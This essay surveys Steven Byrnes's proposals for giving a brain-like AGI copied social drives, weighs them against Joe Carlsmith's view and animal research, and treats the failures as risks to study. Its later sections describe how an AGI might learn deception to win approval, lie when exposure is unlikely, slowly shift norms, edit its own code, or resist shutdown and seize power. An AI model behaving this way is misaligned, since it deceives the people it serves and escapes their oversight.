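Byrnes also thinks Sympathy Reward would be dangerous by itself. An AGI that wanted only for people to feel good might strap everyone to a table and connect them to a heroin drip. He relies on Approval Reward to prevent this, because it leads people to respect one another's wishes and to take pride in doing so. Mice comfort one another, so they may well have something like sympathy, but chimpanzees seem to have little or no concern for approval. This is a serious problem for a specification taken from animals, because it might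 provide Sympathy Reward without Approval Reward.

He is not confident in the whole design either. In a reply to a reader of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he said he had "strong concerns" that Approval Reward wouldn't work on an AGI, but no proof that it couldn't. His favourite plan in mid-2026 is an AGI that wants to find out the truth about the dangers of AI and tell people about it. He introduces this plan with "I hate it and expect it to fail", but thinks the alternatives are worse. He also says it would be surprising if the best way to align an AGI turned out to be imitating biology.

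### Safe motives that aren't human

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, doubts that an AI needs especially human motives to be safe. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he distinguishes an AI's long-run goals from whether it turns down chances to go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or seizing power. He wants an AI that checks whether each action follows the instructions and refuses any that don't.

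Strange drives, like familiar ones, could produce that refusal. Carlsmith compares this to software that sorts photographs, which may recognise cats well enough to be useful even though it makes mistakes no person would make. Similarly, an AI with some desire for power could be safe if its aversion to rogue actions and to failed attempts outweighed that desire, particularly if people also limited what it could do.

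He thinks it is harder to predict how strange motives will apply to a new situation, and that an AI with a long-term goal may find a harmful way to achieve it that none of its prohibitions covers. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange drives to restrain an AI that is smarter than people. He is still more hopeful than Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* he is answering.

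Carlsmith is writing about AIs built with current methods, which learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human text early in their training. A brain-like AGI might not have these concepts so early. Its reward code would be running before it had learned what an instruction is, so its programmers would face the symbol grounding problem. Byrnes says he doesn't know how to make a complicated goal described in ordinary language such an AGI's single overriding aim, though he has ideas for goals that involve people's feelings.

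If somebody solved that problem, the age of human drives would matter much less to designers, because they would no longer need to copy them. Until then, the two writers' positions are closer than they look, since both want an AI that cares about what kind of act it is performing as well as its consequences. Byrnes looks for this in human pride because humans are the example he has.

### The compassion circuit, part by part

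Suppose an AGI looks after an elderly man at home. While it is sorting out his bills, he drops a cup and looks upset. The simplified product multiplies how much he counts as a friend (0.5), his distress (−0.8) and the arousal that noticing him produces. If the arousal is 0.5, his distress has a value of −0.2 to the AGI. That outweighs the loss of 0.05 it feels from leaving the bills, so it goes to help. If the arousal is 0.1, the value is only −0.04, and the AGI carries on with the bills.

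In a person, arousal shows in the heart, the skin and the pupils. The AGI has none of these, so a programmer would have to choose the number. The table lists sources the programmer could consult for each part of the circuit.

| Part | What animal work could supply | What researchers must measure in people | What no one has located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a person | Innate detectors for faces, movement and touch, and where they send their signals | Which cues count, and how well a voice, a picture or a mere thought works | The "thinking of a conspecific" flag |
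| Friend-or-enemy value | How company changes whom a rat will free; how receptors help a vole to value one partner | The value strangers start with, and how far a kindness or a quarrel moves it | The cells that hold the value, and whatever reverses the reward for an enemy |
| Arousal | The pathways that raise arousal when animals meet | The size of the jolt from eye contact, and how much it varies between people | The place where arousal multiplies a social reward and doesn't just accompany it |
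| Readout of feeling | Whether neurons that learned from an animal's own pain also respond to a cagemate's | Which feelings people read this way, and for how long | The readout itself, and the switch that stops learning while it happens |

Animal research is most useful for specifying the detectors. Byrnes draws on studies of the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that reacts to simple visual patterns and that neuroscientists can record from in mice. The gaps are worst for the readout, which the rest of the circuit depends on.

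Some of those gaps may matter less to an engineer than to a neuroscientist, because programmers, unlike the genome, can examine a network after it has learned. Byrnes describes three ways to give an AGI concepts of emotion that the reward code can use. The AGI could have human-like emotions and a copy of the brain's readout. It could watch many people, and programmers could then search for the concepts it had formed and label them. Or programmers could write the concepts by hand, which he suspects makes little sense because so much of a concept's meaning lies in its links to everything else. He leans towards the second option.

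If that works, the AGI doesn't need the brain's own readout. But programmers then have to decide whether to keep correcting the labels. If they continue, the AGI may come to want whatever earns the label "he is pleased", even when the man isn't pleased. If they stop, its reactions may no longer suit the world as it later understands it. Byrnes has no solution, and thinks any plan will have to accept one of these problems.

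Engineers have no similar shortcut for setting the strengths. They can build a good face detector without studying mice, but the detector doesn't determine how much a stranger's face should matter.

### Three standards

A specification might be enough to give an AGI some kindly motive, to give it the range of social motives people have, or to keep it safe in conditions no human has faced, and these are very different goals.

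Animals could probably supply the first. Mice groom stressed companions, and Frans de Waal (2012) cites several thousand observations of chimpanzees after fights, in which bystanders put an arm around the loser and the loser became calmer. On the conserved-drive view, this same old drive is behind human compassion. On the retuning view, the animal drive may be weaker than ours but would still produce some help. The new-circuit view also allows for older drives, so an AGI given a copy of them would probably be kind in some respects even if it lacked whatever humans had added. The bigger obstacle is the mechanism. If a mouse comforts its neighbour because of a smell, the specification would be useless to an AGI whose input is video.

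The human range of social motives is more demanding, and the three views lead to different research programmes. If the conserved-drive view is right, circuits and strengths taken from animals should be enough once the AGI has a rich world model and a human culture to learn from. If evolution retuned the circuits, researchers would need to find the human settings. Byrnes hopes personality research will reveal them, assuming that people differ because their innate drives differ in strength.

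The alternative is to find the right settings by trial and error. Four settings with five plausible values each give 625 combinations. If raising each AGI took a week, trying them one after another would take about 12 years. Raising many at once would shorten this, but someone would still have to judge the character of all 625 AGIs, and the callous ones would have a reason to hide their callousness.

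On the new-circuit view, no amount of adjustment would make a specification taken from animals sufficient. Researchers would have to study human brains, because studying mice wouldn't reveal what was missing. Byrnes thinks a complete wiring diagram of a human brain, plus an enormous amount of work to interpret it, might be enough for a full model of human emotions.

None of the three views implies that an AGI would be safe outside human conditions. If an AGI resembled people in every respect, its designers could expect it to behave as people do, but Byrnes points out that it won't. It may have no body, think far faster than we do, run on ten times as many artificial neurons as a human brain could hold, and have drives copied from an incomplete map. Its designers would therefore need a theory of how drives and experience combine to produce motives, which nobody has.

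The conserved-drive view helps most with the other two standards but is the least reassuring on this one. If people care about fairness because rewards inherited from animal ancestors acted on a human world model in a human society, an AGI with the same rewards but different training could end up caring about something else. A circuit devoted to a human motive might make that motive depend more on the code and less on training, so designers might have some reason to hope the new-circuit view is true, provided someone could find the circuit.

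Retuning the drives means balancing their strengths. Byrnes notes that an extremely strong Sympathy Reward would overwhelm every other want and an extremely weak one would do nothing, so a strength somewhere in between should be useful, though he doesn't know where. Human settings are an obvious place to start, but they evolved in creatures that couldn't rearrange the world to satisfy a single want.

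### How copied drives could fail

Byrnes worries that an AGI might draw its moral circle in the wrong place, treating people as most of us treat bacteria or spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears. He would prefer to tune the detectors to people alone and let animals benefit from people's desire to see them treated well, but this would leave animals unprotected wherever people don't much care about them.

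When a reader asked whether an AGI's drives should respond to photographs and cartoons, Byrnes answered that he doesn't want an AGI to care about the welfare of a photograph. Yet he also proposes training it on large amounts of online video, where every person it sees is an image. The detectors would have to respond to images while the AGI learned that images have no feelings. Most adults today do this easily, but Byrnes speculates that people in the Near East before about 1300 to 800 BC did not, and that this is why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their statues.

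A complete human specification would have both faults. One taken from rats might limit concern to an even narrower group. If an AGI learned whom to help the way the fostered rats did, it might care only about the sort of people it had grown up with.

An AGI could also win approval by deception. Suppose it wants the approval of a man called Hugh, who approves of honest work but also of flattery and of work with mistakes he hasn't noticed. The only thing these cases have in common is that Hugh looks pleased, so the AGI learns to make him look pleased. Byrnes thinks it would learn to seem honest sooner than it would learn to be honest, because knowing how it comes across to Hugh helps it predict what he will do next.

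People have this fault too. Some 5-year-olds, for example, exaggerated how many stickers they had shared. A human specification would reproduce the fault in a system that might lie much better than any child. An animal specification with no Approval Reward would avoid this fault but also lack the restraint that Byrnes wants approval to provide.

Byrnes's remedy is to let a non-social drive shape what the AGI is proud of. People who love wine tend to admire others who love it, and so come to take pride in their own knowledge of it. An AGI that hated being confused might similarly admire clear thinkers and take pride in explaining things honestly. Byrnes explains his own scrupulous honesty this way, though the example is a single self-report. The proposal gives animal research a further use, because other mammals also have a curiosity drive, but the pride would still have to come from something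 like Approval Reward.

The last of these failures would come with power. Many people keep to norms partly because someone might find out if they didn't. Leaving other motives aside, the temptation to lie is roughly

value of lying = gain − (chance of exposure × shame) − lost pride

Suppose the gain from lying is 0.1, the shame of exposure is 0.5, and pride has no effect. With a 30% chance of exposure, lying is worth 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05, so the speaker tells the truth. For an AGI that could reduce the chance to one in a thousand, lying would be worth almost 0.1. If each lie also reduced its pride by 0.15, whether or not anyone found out, lying would be worth about −0.05 and the AGI would tell the truth.

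The answer therefore depends on whether pride survives without an audience. Byrnes considers both sides at length. People who have unchecked power over others often behave terribly. On the other side, Lee Kuan Yew led Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly humble. Lee is a weak example, because he still had to think about voters, colleagues and foreign governments. Byrnes concludes that some forms of pride could withstand an extreme imbalance of power, but that designers can't expect them to appear automatically.

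Pride might also weaken gradually. An AGI that respected social norms but also wanted everyone to be blissful could shift the norms a little each year until people accepted the heroin drip. Byrnes, arguing the optimistic side, replies that an AGI with foresight would notice the pattern and disapprove of it. Human history can't show whether pride would hold even in an AGI with a perfect copy of human drives, because no person has ever been certain of escaping everyone's judgement.

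### What an upbringing can add

Byrnes argues that raising an AGI in a loving family, as newcomers to the subject often suggest, wouldn't be enough to make it kind. Families have raised wolves and chimpanzees with great affection, and it sometimes ended with serious injuries. Yudkowsky made the same point about AI years earlier, arguing that a child responds to kindness by becoming kind only because the child is built to respond that way, and that programmers would have to build this response into an AGI.

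The learning equation shows why. If a parent's smile has no innate value and predicts nothing else with innate value, r is 0 at every smile, and V stays at 0 however often the parent smiles. If the smile reliably comes before something the AGI innately finds rewarding, such as extra computing time, the AGI will learn to value smiles as the child valued the doorbell, and could lose interest in them when the rewards stop.

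Byrnes also thinks the effects of a good childhood would fade if they didn't suit the drives. Parents can shape how a child behaves at home, but an adult who has lived for years in a distant city tends to settle into whatever suits her. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after training, so he advises designers to start by assuming that its drives and the real world will matter most in the end.

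He treats this only as a first approximation. People from different cultures differ in what they consider a good life, and children who grow up in severe neglect can suffer lasting harm. An AGI might also do something irreversible before later experience could correct it. It could even edit its own code to make its childhood values permanent. A bad upbringing could therefore do great damage even to an AGI with excellent drives.

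Upbringing matters most if the conserved-drive view is right, because the rewards humans share with other animals would then need a culture to develop into concern for honesty or fairness. The designers of a brain-like AGI would then have to supply some version of that culture.

Developers might not have time to give an AGI enough human conversation. Byrnes suggests that an AGI could perhaps learn a thousand times faster than a person, which would fit 20 years of experience into about a week. If it also needed 5,000 hours of conversation at human speed, the conversation alone would take about 30 weeks without breaks. A company that provided it would fall behind one that had persuaded itself it was unnecessary. To save time, several copies could talk to different people at once and then pool what they had learned, though perhaps with some loss.

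An AGI could watch video at many times normal speed. Byrnes thinks video could engage Sympathy Reward, since a viewer can care how the people on the screen feel. It couldn't engage Approval Reward, because nobody in a recording is reacting to the viewer. Approval Reward, which chimpanzees appear to lack, would therefore take the most human time to educate.

Programmers could decide whom the AGI admires by setting those values directly, and so influence whose approval it seeks. Parents don't have this control, because teenagers choose their own idols, often badly. But somebody would have to choose whom the AGI admires, and a company might well choose its own executives.
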